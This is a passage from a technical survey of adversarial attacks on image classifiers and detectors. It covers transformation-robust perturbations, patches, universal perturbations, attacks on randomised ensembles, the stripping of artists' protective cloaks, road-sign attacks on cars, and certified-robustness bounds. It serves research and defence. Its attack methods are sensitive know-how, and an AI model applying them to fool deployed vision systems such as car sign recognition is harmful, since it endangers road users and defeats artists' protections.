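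Some perturbations reduced detection more from further away. Among 30 signs perturbed to fool a separate sign classifier, the single-step versions lowered the detection rate at 1.5 metres to 7%, from 30% for unaltered signs. At 0.5 metres, the rate fell from 67% to 47%. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the coarser pattern of these perturbations, which remains visible at a greater distance.

They also attached printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. The detector rarely failed. In one run it labelled a perturbed sign a sports ball in two frames and recognised it in all the others. They concluded that a car could take a majority vote over recent frames.

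None of these attacks accounted for distance or angle during the search, so the experiments could not rule out a suitable perturbation. Lu and colleagues recognised this and asked whether anyone could build an example that works under most viewing conditions. Later that year, three of the four researchers built such examples for detectors in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017). Their patterns fooled YOLO and Faster R-CNN across video sequences and as physical objects, but the perturbations had to be large.

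### What happened when the search included the transformations

The 2018 EOT experiments of Athalye and colleagues answered the same question for classifiers. They attacked Inception-v3, the network Kurakin and colleagues had used, and chose every target class at random. For flat images, they used the moderate rotations, rescaling and lighting changes described earlier. Solid objects needed a wider transformation distribution:

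| Transformation | Simulated objects | Printed objects |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | any | any |
| Camera distance | 2.5 to 3.0 | 2.5 to 3.0 |
| Sideways or vertical shift | up to 0.05 | up to 0.05 |
| Added brightness | none | −0.15 to 0.15 |
| Brightness multiplied by | none | 0.5 to 2.0 |
| Each colour multiplied by | none | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Noise (standard deviation) | none | 0 to 0.1 |

Both versions also varied the background colour. The printed version added a small random offset to each colour channel to allow for 3D printing errors, which varied from one print to the next.

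The researchers attacked 1,000 ImageNet images and tested each under 1,000 random transformations. On average, the classifier predicted the target class in 96.4% of the views and the true class in 0.9%. For solid objects, they made 200 textures, one for each of 20 target classes on each of 10 3D models, such as a sofa and a taxi, and rendered each texture in 100 random poses. The average success rate was 83.4%, with a standard deviation of 21.7 points, because a minority of the objects had much lower success rates than the rest.

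They then 3D-printed a turtle meant to be classified as a rifle and a baseball meant to be classified as an espresso, and took 100 photographs of each.

| Object | Target class | Another wrong class | Correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The baseball therefore succeeded as an untargeted attack in 90% of the photographs. Many of the non-target wrong answers were still close to the target, such as "revolver" for the turtle and "coffee" for the baseball. The model had recognised unaltered prints of both objects in every photograph.

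These results refute the idea that changing the viewpoint is enough to make a classifier safe. They don't show that an attack can stay invisible, because the method penalized visible change instead of setting a fixed limit on it, and some of the objects look noticeably altered. The attackers also had full access to the model.

*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) tested fixed ℓ∞ budgets from 2/255 to 16/255 on printed images photographed with a phone. Ordinary single-step and PGD perturbations no longer worked after printing. When the attack calculated its loss from the model's predictions on the photographed version, accuracy fell to zero in many cases. These perturbations performed poorly as digital files because the attack had optimized them for the photographed prints.

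### Training a patch on part of the range

An adversarial patch is a printed sticker that covers a small part of the scene and can change those pixels completely. The attacker usually makes one patch to work in any scene, without knowing how large it will appear or at what angle. In *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None*, Fendley, Lennon and colleagues (2020) used EOT to train patches on part of the range of sizes or angles, then tested them on the whole range. They attacked a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with patches for 100 target classes and tested each patch on 512 images.

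Size mattered more than rotation or position. Success dropped sharply when the patch's side was less than about 30% of the image's edge, or 67 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide. A patch that size covers about 9% of the image. Patches trained at large sizes worked better at small sizes than patches trained at small sizes worked at large ones. Fendley and colleagues think that a larger patch depends less on individual pixels, so more of its pattern survives when it shrinks. Training can't make a patch work at every size, because a camera can always be far enough away to make the patch tiny.

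In the rotation experiments, patches trained on a wide range of angles had a lower peak success rate than those trained on a narrow range, but a higher average over all angles. For example, suppose that one patch succeeds 95% of the time within 36° of upright and 20% of the time elsewhere, while another succeeds 70% of the time at every angle. Angles within 36° of upright make up a fifth of the full circle, so the first patch averages only 35%. The first patch is still better for an attacker who can be sure that the camera will be nearly level.

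The researchers suggest that different parts of a patch compete during training. A region that is very effective at one angle may interfere at another, so training on a wide range of angles requires a compromise between them.

Position had a smaller effect. The researchers placed patches either at random or on the parts of the image that mattered most or least to the model's answer. Patches generally worked best when training and testing used the same placement rule, but those trained at random positions did nearly as well at the most important positions as patches trained there. The target class made a much larger difference. With random placement in both training and testing, the average success rate was 94.8% for the 15 easiest target classes and 34.9% for the 15 hardest.

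Since small patches fail, Fendley and colleagues also tried large, partly transparent ones. A patch whose side is 45% of the image edge, with an average opacity of 44%, hides about as much of the scene as an opaque patch whose side is 30% of the edge. When the two kinds hid the same amount, the transparent patches generally performed better. But this measure covers only how much of the scene is hidden, and the researchers did not test whether people notice the transparent patches less.

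### Transformations the attacker cannot predict

Fendley and colleagues knew the full range of sizes and angles and deliberately left out part of it, but a real attacker may not know what kind of change to expect. Xu and Singh (2022) studied this problem in *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations*. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that fools a model when added to most images. In their setting, the transformation changes the pattern before it is added to the image, as when weather alters a sticker on a camera lens.

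They transformed each pattern at random 738 times and counted the versions that still fooled the model on at least 60% of test images. The number 738 comes from a statistical bound. To estimate a share to within ψ, with a probability of at least 1 − φ, it is enough to draw

n ≥ ln(2/φ) / (2ψ²)

samples, and ψ = φ = 0.05 gives 738. The bound requires draws from a well-defined distribution, which Xu and Singh could guarantee for random noise but not for all the other transformations.

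On ImageNet, no transformed version of a standard universal perturbation passed this test under rotations of up to 20°. When the search included those rotations, 69.9% of the transformed versions passed with plain gradient descent and 93.2% with the paper's method, which keeps improving the perturbation until its estimated success is high enough.

For unknown transformations, they trained on random mixtures of three general operations, which distort an image's shape, colours and frequency content. The table compares this with training on fog alone.

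| Tested on | Trained on general operations | Trained on fog |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 78.8% | 95.2% |
| Snow | 77.8% | 69.5% |
| JPEG compression | 73.3% | 3.9% |
| Mixed rotation, shift, shear, scaling and brightness | 58.3% | 0.1% |

Fog training also worked on snow, which looks similar, but on almost nothing else. General training did somewhat worse on fog but worked fairly well on everything. A pattern trained directly on the transformations in the last row scored 86.4%, so knowing the transformations in advance still helped. All these results come from simulation, because the researchers had no equipment to print transparent stickers. They expect the method to fail against adversarially trained models.

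Resistance to one disturbance sometimes extends to others. In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018) optimised perturbations to withstand only Gaussian noise, but these perturbations also survived rotation, blur and JPEG compression more often than ordinary ones did. Averaging over noise removes the fine, erratic part of the gradient, and patterns built on that part are probably the first to fail under any processing.

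In *Robust Adversarial Attacks Against Unknown Disturbances via Inverse Gradient Sample*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced random sampling with a search for the worst case. Their attack, IGSA, draws random noise, adjusts it to do the most damage to the current adversarial example, then improves the example against that noise. The table shows targeted success on VGG19, an ImageNet network, at ε = 16/255. BSR is an earlier attack that shuffles and rotates blocks of the image while building the adversarial example.

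| Attack | Blur | JPEG | 10° rotation | Resizing, 5° rotation and perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8.3% | 2.1% | 43.8% | 0.0% |
| BSR | 39.6% | 31.3% | 83.3% | 10.4% |
| PGD with EOT | 87.5% | 93.8% | 79.2% | 27.1% |
| IGSA | 87.5% | 95.8% | 96.7% | 35.4% |

BSR did well under rotation, which resembles its training, and poorly under the other changes. Even IGSA usually failed when several mild distortions were combined. Its lead over EOT on these combined distortions was larger on a ResNet-34 (50.8% to 22.9%) but nearly disappeared on a vision transformer (27.0% to 26.7%). Nearly all the VGG19 percentages are multiples of 1/48, so the number of test images was probably small.

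Zhang and colleagues argue that random sampling rarely comes close to the worst disturbance. In a space of m dimensions, the distance from the worst point to the nearest of n random samples shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/m), so halving it takes 2^m times as many samples. Random sampling is therefore impractical for arbitrary noise on every pixel of a photograph. But a rotation has only one parameter, so halving the distance takes only twice as many samples. This helps explain why EOT works well with small batches when the attacker knows which kinds of change to expect.

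A perturbation can have a different effect for each transformation. In *Transform-Dependent Adversarial Attacks*, Tan, Cai and Asif (2024) made single perturbations that each produced three different target classes, one when the image was at about half size, one at full size and one at one and a half times full size. At ε = 8/255, the perturbations produced the intended class 95% of the time on a ResNet-50. The attacker can also choose the correct class as the target at one of the sizes. An image that a model classifies correctly at full size may therefore still fool a model that shrinks it first.

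### Protective cloaks for artists

Perturbations used to protect images also have to survive later processing. Image generators can learn to imitate an artist's style from samples of the artist's work. *Glaze* (2023) describes a tool that adds a small perturbation, called a cloak, to a picture before the artist publishes it, so that a model trained on the picture learns the style badly. The picture isn't an adversarial example in the strict sense, because the cloak acts on training and not on a single classification. But the cloak also fails if processing removes it.

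The Glaze paper reports tests in which transforming the pictures did not defeat the protection. Adding noise, for instance, weakened the protection but also taught the model to produce noisy pictures.

*Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) reached the opposite conclusion. It measured the success rate as the share of people who preferred imitations based on protected art to imitations based on unprotected art, so a rate of 50% would mean that the protection made no difference. Glaze was often ineffective even when the imitator did nothing to remove it. The best single countermeasure was to add noise and then enlarge the picture with an upscaling model, which avoids noisy output. Its median success rate was 40%, whereas the original evaluation of Glaze had reported a success rate of at most 10% for such countermeasures. The rate was similar for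 historical artists (42.2%) and for contemporary artists who hardly appear in the model's training data (43.5%).

The imitator has an advantage because the artist has to choose a cloak before publishing. The imitator can later try several kinds of processing, including ones that didn't exist when the artist chose the cloak. When the researchers picked the best of four methods for each artist, the results for more than half of the artists were indistinguishable from imitations of unprotected art.

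### Road signs and commercial cars

Researchers have moved from testing road sign attacks on printed sheets in a laboratory to testing them on commercial cars. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving conditions. The attack applied a wide range of random transformations to the sign during the search for an effective alteration.

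A broader test found that such successes are uncommon. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs from four cars, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. They designed the stickers on publicly available recognition models because manufacturers keep their own models secret. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack, public model and car, 28 had no effect and 2 worked every time, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The average in the papers that introduced the attacks was 51.6%. Poor reproduction doesn't explain the gap, since the reproduced attacks did about as well as the originals, or better, in the original test settings.

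Wang and colleagues found one likely cause in the way the cars use their detections. Once a car has recognised a sign, it remembers the sign until it has driven past. A hiding attack must therefore succeed at every moment when the car could detect the sign, while an attack that creates a false sign has to succeed only once. If each of n moments is independent and the attack works with probability p at each, the chances are:

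- hiding a sign: pⁿ
- creating a false sign: 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 20 moments, a hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each moment succeeds in 12% of approaches. An attack that has a 10% chance of creating a false sign at each moment succeeds in 88%. Successive video frames resemble each other, so the moments are not really independent, and the true success rate for hiding is probably higher than 12%.

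This memory is harder for an attack to beat than the majority vote Lu and colleagues proposed, because a single correct detection is enough. It supports their view that a moving car is harder to fool than a single photograph suggests, but only for attacks that hide signs. It may not explain all 28 failures, since a sticker designed on one model may never have fooled the different model inside the car. Wang and colleagues therefore also recalculated the results of earlier attacks that had full access to the model. Some that had scored about 50% to 90% by the older measures fell to 6.6% or less when the calculation included the car's memory.

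## Why each added condition costs perturbation budget

An attacker can avoid the failures in the previous section by optimising over more transformations, but the input must then meet more conditions at once. Athalye and colleagues observe that a larger transformation distribution generally requires a larger perturbation. They say an image needs less change to keep its effect under rotations of up to 30° than under rotations, shifts and rescaling together, and a solid object generally needs more change than a flat image. In their simulations, the average colour distance per pixel was 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ for flat images and 5.9 × 10⁻³ for solid objects, about 100 times as much. This ratio is only a rough guide, because they used one fixed penalty weight on distance for the images and tried several for the objects.

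If an adversarial input must fool the model under every transformation in a set, adding transformations can never lower the smallest perturbation required, because any input that works for the larger set also works for the smaller one. Adding transformations can lower it if the attacker only needs to succeed on a certain share of random draws, because easy transformations raise the success rate. This reasoning doesn't determine the size of any increase, which depends on how well the changes that work for one transformation also work for the others.

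### The price of K conditions

Take K transformations. The attacker wants to raise a score equal to the margin with its sign reversed. Let gᵢ be the gradient of this score under transformation i, with respect to the untransformed input. To a linear approximation, a perturbation δ raises the score by gᵢ·δ, and the attack works under that transformation if the rise is at least m. For simplicity, assume that all the gradients have the same length G and that every pair has the same correlation ρ, the cosine of the angle between them.

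With one transformation, the shortest sufficient perturbation has an ℓ2 length of m/G. With K transformations, the minimum follows in three steps:

1. Add up the K conditions, which gives (g₁ + … + g_K)·δ ≥ Km. The length of δ must therefore be at least Km divided by the length of the summed gradient.
2. Calculate that length. Its square contains K terms of G² and K(K − 1) terms of ρG², so the length is G√(K(1 + (K − 1)ρ)).
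3. Point δ along the summed gradient. By symmetry, every score then rises equally, so a δ of the minimum length meets all K conditions.

The result is:

smallest ℓ2 perturbation = (m/G) · √( K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ) ).

The table gives this length for m/G = 0.1.

| Number of conditions K | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| 25 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
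| 100 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 3.16 | 0.31 | 0.14 |

If ρ = 0, progress on one condition does not help with the others, and the required perturbation grows as √K. (An input with 3,072 values can have at most 3,072 gradients at right angles to each other.) If ρ is positive, the required perturbation levels off at m/(G√ρ), however many transformations the attacker adds. With the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5, an attacker can meet only 25 uncorrelated conditions, but a correlation as weak as ρ = 0.04 is enough to meet any number.

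A continuous distribution, such as all rotations within 22.5°, contains infinitely many transformations. By the same argument, the minimum perturbation size is at least m/(G√ρ̄), where ρ̄ is the average correlation between the gradients for two random draws. Tiny rotations have nearly parallel gradients, so they barely increase the perturbation size required.

If neighbouring weights in the linear classifier from the earlier sections have unrelated signs, ρ is close to zero, because shifting the image by one pixel produces a gradient almost at right angles to the original one. An ℓ2 attack needs a perturbation of length 0.90 to fool this classifier at one position. To fool it with the same image at the original position and the eight around it, the attack needs a length of about 2.7 if the margin is 0.5 at all nine.

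The required ℓ∞ budget rises from 4.2/255 for one position to 8.3/255 for two, because only half of the values have weights with the same sign in both positions. Changing any of the others helps in one position exactly as much as it hurts in the other. Nine positions need about 15/255, nearly twice the standard budget.

### Conditions that conflict

A negative ρ means that progress on one condition undoes part of the progress on the others. With m/G = 0.1 and ρ = −0.1, meeting five conditions requires a perturbation of length 0.29, and meeting ten requires 1.0. Meeting eleven is impossible because eleven gradients with this correlation add up to zero.

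Three gradients in a plane, at 120° to each other, also add up to zero. The three score changes then add up to zero for any δ, so they can't all be positive, and no perturbation of any size meets all three conditions. But a perturbation of length 2m/G that points directly away from one gradient meets the other two. The attacker can therefore succeed if the attack only has to work in two thirds of the views. When ρ = 0, by contrast, dropping a tenth of the conditions shortens the perturbation by only about 5%.

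Gradients and required changes usually differ between transformations. For these cases, the single-classifier threshold has a general form, which follows from the minimax theorem of game theory. In the linear model, one perturbation within ε meets all K conditions if and only if

ε · ‖p₁g₁ + … + p_K g_K‖* ≥ p₁m₁ + … + p_K m_K

for every choice of non-negative weights pᵢ that add up to 1. One set of weights that breaks the inequality is enough to prove that no such perturbation exists.

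This analysis is first-order, but a network's gradients change as the input moves. Suppose that moving a distance t in some direction leaves a margin of 1 + t − t² in one view and 1 − t − t² in another. The two gradients initially point in opposite directions, so the linear approximation rules out a common perturbation, but any t above 1.62 fools the network in both views. Curvature can also work against the attacker by making a margin rise again before it reaches zero.

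EOT follows the average of the gradients, so it makes no progress when they cancel, even if the ball contains a useful perturbation. In the example with two views, the average margin is 1 − t², which is flat at t = 0. Apart from sampling noise, a search that starts exactly there stays there, although a successful perturbation lies 1.62 away. In the 120° example, the average gradient is also zero, although some perturbation works in two of the three views.

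Partial cancellation only slows the search. With 100 uncorrelated gradients, the average is a tenth as long as each of them.

### One perturbation against several classifiers

Rotating the input before a model classifies it in effect turns the model into a different classifier of the original input, so fooling one model under K transformations is the same kind of problem as fooling K models at once. In *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, Perdomo and Singer (2019) study an attacker who knows all the classifiers in a set but not which one the defender will use.

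If some input in the ball fools every classifier in a set of two-class linear classifiers, gradient descent can provably get as close to such an input as the attacker likes. The loss it minimises must be the sum of the classifiers' remaining margins, with a margin counted as zero once its classifier is wrong, so that classifiers already fooled no longer affect the search. This sum is convex, so the search can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't also a global one.

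A budget larger than the distance to the furthest decision boundary does not guarantee that such an input exists, although Perdomo and Singer state that it does. Fooling five classifiers with uncorrelated weights and equally distant boundaries requires a budget of √5 (about 2.2) times that distance. For two classifiers with opposite weights, there may be no perturbation of any size that fools both.

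If no single perturbation fools every classifier, a defender who could predict the attacker's perturbation would use a classifier that it doesn't fool. The attacker does better by choosing at random between several perturbations. For instance, against two classifiers with opposite weights, an attacker who adds δ half the time and −δ the other half can fool either classifier in half of the attempts.

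To find the best random mixture, Perdomo and Singer treat the problem as a game and repeat the following steps:

1. Give every classifier the same weight.
2. Find the perturbation that does the most damage to the weighted set.
3. Reduce the weights of the classifiers it fools, so that the next perturbation concentrates on the others.
4. After a set number of rounds, choose at random among all the perturbations found.

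Step 2 is the difficult one because n classifiers with k classes have kⁿ combinations of answers to check, which is 243 for five classifiers and three classes but 10¹⁵ for five ImageNet networks. Perdomo and Singer prove that the problem is NP-hard when the number of classifiers can grow. In *Robustness Verification for Classifier Ensembles*, Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2020) prove that it is also NP-hard to decide whether any random mixture of attacks reaches a given loss against every classifier in a set. They bound the number of perturbations the best mixture needs and encode the problem for general-purpose solvers, which can find a mixture that reaches the given loss or prove that none does.

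Perdomo and Singer tested their method on five linear classifiers for the digits 0 to 2 and on five ImageNet networks, using 100 images for each set. They trained each linear classifier on a random quarter of the pixels, so their weights overlapped little. The table gives the accuracy of whichever classifier resisted the attack best on each image, averaged over the images.

| Attack | Linear, ℓ2 budget 1.3 | ImageNet, ℓ2 budget 0.8 |
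|---|---|---|
| Best attack on a single classifier | 100% | 99% |
| Attack on the average of the classifiers | 55% | 55% |
| One perturbation aimed at the whole set | 30% | 36% |
| Random mixture, gradient search | 52% | 24.2% |
| Random mixture, exact search | 16.8% | not feasible |

In the third row, one perturbation fooled all five ImageNet networks on 64 of the 100 images, so these networks have far more in common than in the formula's worst cases. For the linear classifiers, a single perturbation needed a budget of 1.57 to match the exact mixture's result at 1.3, about 20% more. Attacking the average classifier needed 2.1, because a classifier that is already wrong still affects the average and can outweigh those that are still right.

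In the fourth row, gradient search left the linear classifiers with 52% accuracy, while the exact method left them with 16.8%, so gradient search missed many attacks that existed.

### Randomised ensembles

Some defences use a randomised ensemble, which picks one of several classifiers for each input, with fixed probabilities that the attacker can't influence. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) proposes such a defence, in which each new classifier is trained on adversarial examples made against the earlier ones. Evaluations usually run PGD on the average loss, which is EOT with the choice of classifier as the transformation. The attacker can compute this average exactly, so there is no sampling noise.

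Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, prove that this test can miss an attack that exists. For linear classifiers, each step of the averaged attack is the same as a step against one auxiliary classifier whose weights are a mixture of the real classifiers' weights, and the defence may contain no classifier like it.

Their counterexample consists of two linear classifiers with opposite weights. At the original image the gradients cancel exactly, so the attack never moves, although a large enough step either way would fool one classifier and halve the defence's accuracy. A random starting point would almost always break this tie, but restarts don't solve the problem in general. Suppose two classifiers have margins of 0.8 and gradients of length 1 at right angles, and the ℓ2 budget is 1. There are three relevant perturbations:

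| Perturbation | Length | Classifiers fooled | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along one gradient | 1 | one of two | 0.58 |
| Halfway between the gradients | 1 | none | 0.65 |
| Shortest that reaches both boundaries | 1.13 | both, but outside the ball | – |

The averaged attack moves halfway between the two directions, which lowers each margin by 0.71 and changes neither answer. The average loss is higher there, so a more thorough search for the maximum ends at the same point. In Dbouk and Shanbhag's tests on real networks, ten random restarts made the averaged attack slightly weaker.

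The ARC attack goes through the defence's classifiers one at a time, starting with the one the defence uses most. For each, it estimates the direction and distance to the nearest decision boundary and moves the input far enough in that direction to fool the classifier, if the budget allows. It keeps the change only if the defence's average accuracy doesn't rise. For linear classifiers that all start out correct, ARC always finds a successful perturbation if one exists, though not necessarily the best one.

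The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The randomised pairs use the 2020 defence.

| Network | Single, adversarially trained (PGD) | Randomised pair (averaged PGD) | Randomised pair (ARC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| MobileNetV1 | 49.2% | 59.3% | 44.6% |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 51.9% | 63.9% | 48.7% |

The pairs looked 10 to 15 points better than a single network under the averaged attack but were 3 to 5 points worse under ARC. The gap between the two attacks was even larger for three networks that other researchers had trained to have different weaknesses. Each of the three was about 87% accurate on adversarial examples made for the others but failed completely on those made for itself. A random choice among them scored 43.4% under the averaged attack and 14.9% under ARC.

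Papers disagree somewhat about what an attacker should average. According to *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, averaging the classifiers' scores before computing the loss gives a more efficient attack than averaging the losses. Perdomo and Singer's ImageNet results favour keeping a separate loss for each classifier, but their loss, unlike an ordinary average of losses, ignores classifiers that are already wrong.

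Choosing at random between classifiers can still help if a single perturbation often can't fool them all. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) gives the exact condition for two classifiers. Let η₁ and η₂ be their error rates under attack, and let P be the share of images on which the attacker can fool each classifier separately but not both with one perturbation. Random choice beats the better classifier only if P exceeds the difference between η₁ and η₂. The best policy is then to use each classifier half the time, which gives an error rate of (η₁ + η₂ − P)/2. With error rates of 50% and 60% and P = 20%, the pair's error rate is 45%. With P = 5%, the defender should use the first classifier alone.

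For M classifiers in order of error rate, from η₁ (the lowest) to η_M, the error rate η of any randomised ensemble satisfies

min over k of (ηₖ / k) ≤ η ≤ η_M.

The lower limit applies when the attacker can fool only one classifier at a time. If five classifiers each have an error rate of 58%, choosing among them at random could in principle reduce it to 11.6%. Dbouk and Shanbhag trained five ResNet-20 networks for this purpose. The first network alone had an error rate of 58.0% under ARC, and the ensemble had 52.7%. The ensemble therefore missed most of the possible gain, probably because perturbations that fool one network tend to fool the others too. In the formula, this corresponds to positively correlated gradients, which keep the perturbation needed to fool all five networks small.

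### One perturbation for many images

A universal perturbation has to meet a separate condition for each image. *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) starts with flat decision boundaries. If the directions of the shortest paths from each image to the boundary all lie in an r-dimensional space, some pattern with a length proportional to √r flips most images when the attacker either adds or subtracts it. This is the √K law with the number of independent directions in place of the number of images. For a linear classifier with ten classes, r is at most 9, so √r is at most 3, compared with √3,072 ≈ 55 for random noise on a CIFAR-10 image.

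In deep networks, these directions fill many more dimensions than there are classes, so the flat model predicts larger patterns than attackers actually need. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues explain the difference by curvature. In a few directions, the boundary bends towards the data around most images, so a step in any of those directions crosses it early. If the boundary has a curvature of at least κ in most directions of an r-dimensional space, with the distance to the boundary as the unit of length, they prove that a pattern of length

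√(2 ln(2/q) / r) / κ + 1/√κ

fools all but a share q of the images, plus a small allowance for images without the required curvature. With κ = 0.1, r = 100 and q = 0.1, the length is 5.6. The number of images doesn't appear in the formula, and more shared directions make the attack cheaper.

To test this, they used 100 images to find the most curved directions of a small CIFAR-10 network and then drew random patterns from those directions. The patterns were a fifth as long as the random noise needed to fool the network, and they fooled it on nearly 85% of new images. The usual algorithm for universal perturbations did about equally well but needed at least 2,000 images. Patterns drawn from the flat model's directions did worse. For these networks, the linear formula therefore overestimates how much larger a perturbation must be when conditions are added.

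*One Noise to Rule Them All* (2024) adds the same noise pattern to pictures of an object taken from different views, while EOT can change the object itself before the camera captures it.

In *Multi-attacks*, Fort (2023) set a harder task, requiring one perturbation to send every image in a batch to its own randomly chosen class. The attack was on a ResNet-50 with 1,000 ImageNet classes, using CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels. Fort minimised the average loss over the batch with 200 steps of the Adam optimiser. In batches of up to about 160, every image reached its assigned class. Larger batches produced more successes in total but also some failures, probably because the search concentrated on the easier images.

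Fort explains the result with a counting argument. Suppose that N regions, each belonging to some class, surround every image, and that a perturbation moves each image into a region of a random class. With C classes, the chance that all n images land in the right class is 1/Cⁿ. A successful perturbation is likely to exist if N/Cⁿ is at least 1, so the largest possible batch is about

n = log N / log C.

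For 100 images and 1,000 classes, N would have to be about 10³⁰⁰. Fort concludes that a defender can't realistically add all of an image's misclassified neighbours to the training set.

However, the argument treats the search as random, while gradient descent optimizes the perturbation for all the images together. In the linear model, 160 uncorrelated conditions need only √160, or about 12.6, times the perturbation budget of one, and a perturbation with 150,528 values has more than enough freedom to satisfy them all. The real number of conditions is higher, because each target class also has to outscore 999 others. Fort's result may therefore reflect the attacker's freedom more than the number of regions.

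The effect of resolution fits this explanation. Fort perturbed images at lower resolutions and enlarged them for the same network, so the attacker had fewer values to choose. Fewer images reached their targets, and the perturbations had larger ℓ∞ norms. When Fort averaged the scores of up to ten small CIFAR-10 networks, the attack reached fewer targets as the ensemble grew. Networks trained on random labels were easier to attack than networks trained on real labels.

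Fort also attacked 64 copies of one image, each with different random noise and its own target class. With little noise the attack failed, because one perturbation can't move nearly identical images into 64 different classes. The copies became as easy to attack as 64 separate images only when the noise was so strong that the network no longer recognised the original. Correlated gradients help when an attacker wants the same answer in every view, as in EOT, but make it harder to get a different answer for each view.

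One input can therefore meet well over a hundred conditions, but not necessarily within a standard budget. Fort set no limit on the perturbation's size and describes its ℓ∞ norms as "pretty large" next to 8/255, even at the highest resolution. In the linear model, a budget ε allows at most (εG/m)² uncorrelated conditions, so halving the budget cuts that maximum to a quarter. If 160 images were the most Fort's perturbation could handle, a perturbation a quarter of the size would handle about ten.

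More recent attacks are designed to reduce the number of conditions that one pattern has to meet. *Dual-Flow* (2025) describes methods that train one generator to produce a perturbation for whichever target class the attacker requests, so no single pattern has to serve every target. In other settings the attacker can't avoid the extra conditions. *LAMP* (2026) attacks models that read several images at once. It assumes that the attacker posts pictures online and can't control how many of them the model will see or in what order, so the perturbation has to work in any position, even when most of the other images are unaltered.

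## Transformations that no single input can survive

An attacker can often meet extra conditions by using more of the perturbation budget, but against some transformations no budget is large enough. The extreme case is the earlier example from Athalye and colleagues, which replaces every pixel with a random value. The model then receives static with the same distribution whether the attacker submitted an image of a cat, an altered version of it or a blank image, so the choice of input can't change the probability of any answer.

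The attacker has no influence over the attack success rate, but the rate isn't necessarily zero. If the transformations turn every image into static and the model labels all static "jellyfish", a targeted attack with that target succeeds every time, but the unaltered photograph would get the same label.

In a milder version, the transformation overwrites each pixel independently with 99% probability. If an attacker changes ten pixels, there is a 90.4% chance (0.99¹⁰) that all ten are overwritten, and the model then receives the same input as it would without the attack. The attack can therefore raise the success rate by at most 9.6 percentage points. The random-deletion certificates described earlier use the same idea. But an attacker who faintly changes all 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image almost always keeps a few of the changes, so this argument sets no useful limit on that attack.

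### A limit that holds for every model

The general version of this argument uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Let P be the distribution of the transformed original t(x), and Q the distribution of the transformed attack t(x′). Let s be any score between 0 and 1 that depends only on what the model receives, such as the probability of the target class. Then

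|average of s under Q − average of s under P| ≤ TV(P, Q).

The proof takes three steps, with p and q as the probability densities of P and Q:

1. The rise in the average score is the integral of s(z) · (q(z) − p(z)) over every input z that the model might receive.
2. Let A be the set of inputs where q is larger than p. Outside A, the integrand is never positive, so leaving that part out cannot lower the total. Inside A, s is at most 1. The rise is therefore at most the integral of q − p over A.
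3. That integral equals Q(A) − P(A), a difference between two probabilities of the same event, so it is at most TV(P, Q). Swapping P and Q gives the same limit for a fall.

*On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (Pinot, Meunier and colleagues, 2021) proves the corresponding result for error rates. If the distance between the two distributions is at most 0.1 for every permitted perturbation, an attack can raise the error rate by at most 10 percentage points. The proof doesn't depend on the model's architecture or the strength of the search. Further processing can't help the attacker, because applying the same function to both distributions never increases the distance between them. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes noise-based certificates in these terms, as limits on the average of a bounded function when an attack shifts the distribution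 of inputs.

The bound can also be used to work out, from an attack's success rate, how much information a transformation must have left intact. In the flat-image experiments of Athalye and colleagues, the classifier chose the target class in 0.01% of the views of the original images and 96.4% of the views of the attacked images. The distance between the two sets of views must therefore have averaged at least 0.96, so those rotations, shifts and lighting changes hid almost none of the difference between the original and attacked images.

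### How much Gaussian noise hides

Suppose the transformation adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value. P and Q are then two clouds of the same shape whose centres lie ‖δ‖₂ apart. They differ only along the direction of δ, where they form two bell curves, and Q is the higher one beyond the midpoint. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For a perturbation of ℓ2 length ε, Q gives the far side of the midpoint a probability of Φ(ε/2σ) and P gives it 1 − Φ(ε/2σ), so

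TV(P, Q) = 2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1.

With σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.5, the distance is about 0.38. If the model correctly classifies 90% of the noisy copies of the original image, it still correctly classifies at least 52% of the noisy copies of the attacked image.

This bound is looser than necessary. A class loses the full 0.38 only if its region ends exactly at the midpoint, and it would then have started with a probability of 0.69 instead of 0.9. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, therefore look for the worst classifier among those that start at the observed probability p. An argument similar to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a statistical result about the best way to tell two distributions apart, shows that it is a linear classifier with its boundary at right angles to δ. To give the correct class a probability of p, this boundary must lie at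 a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from the original. The perturbation moves the image towards it by ε, which leaves a probability of

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ ).

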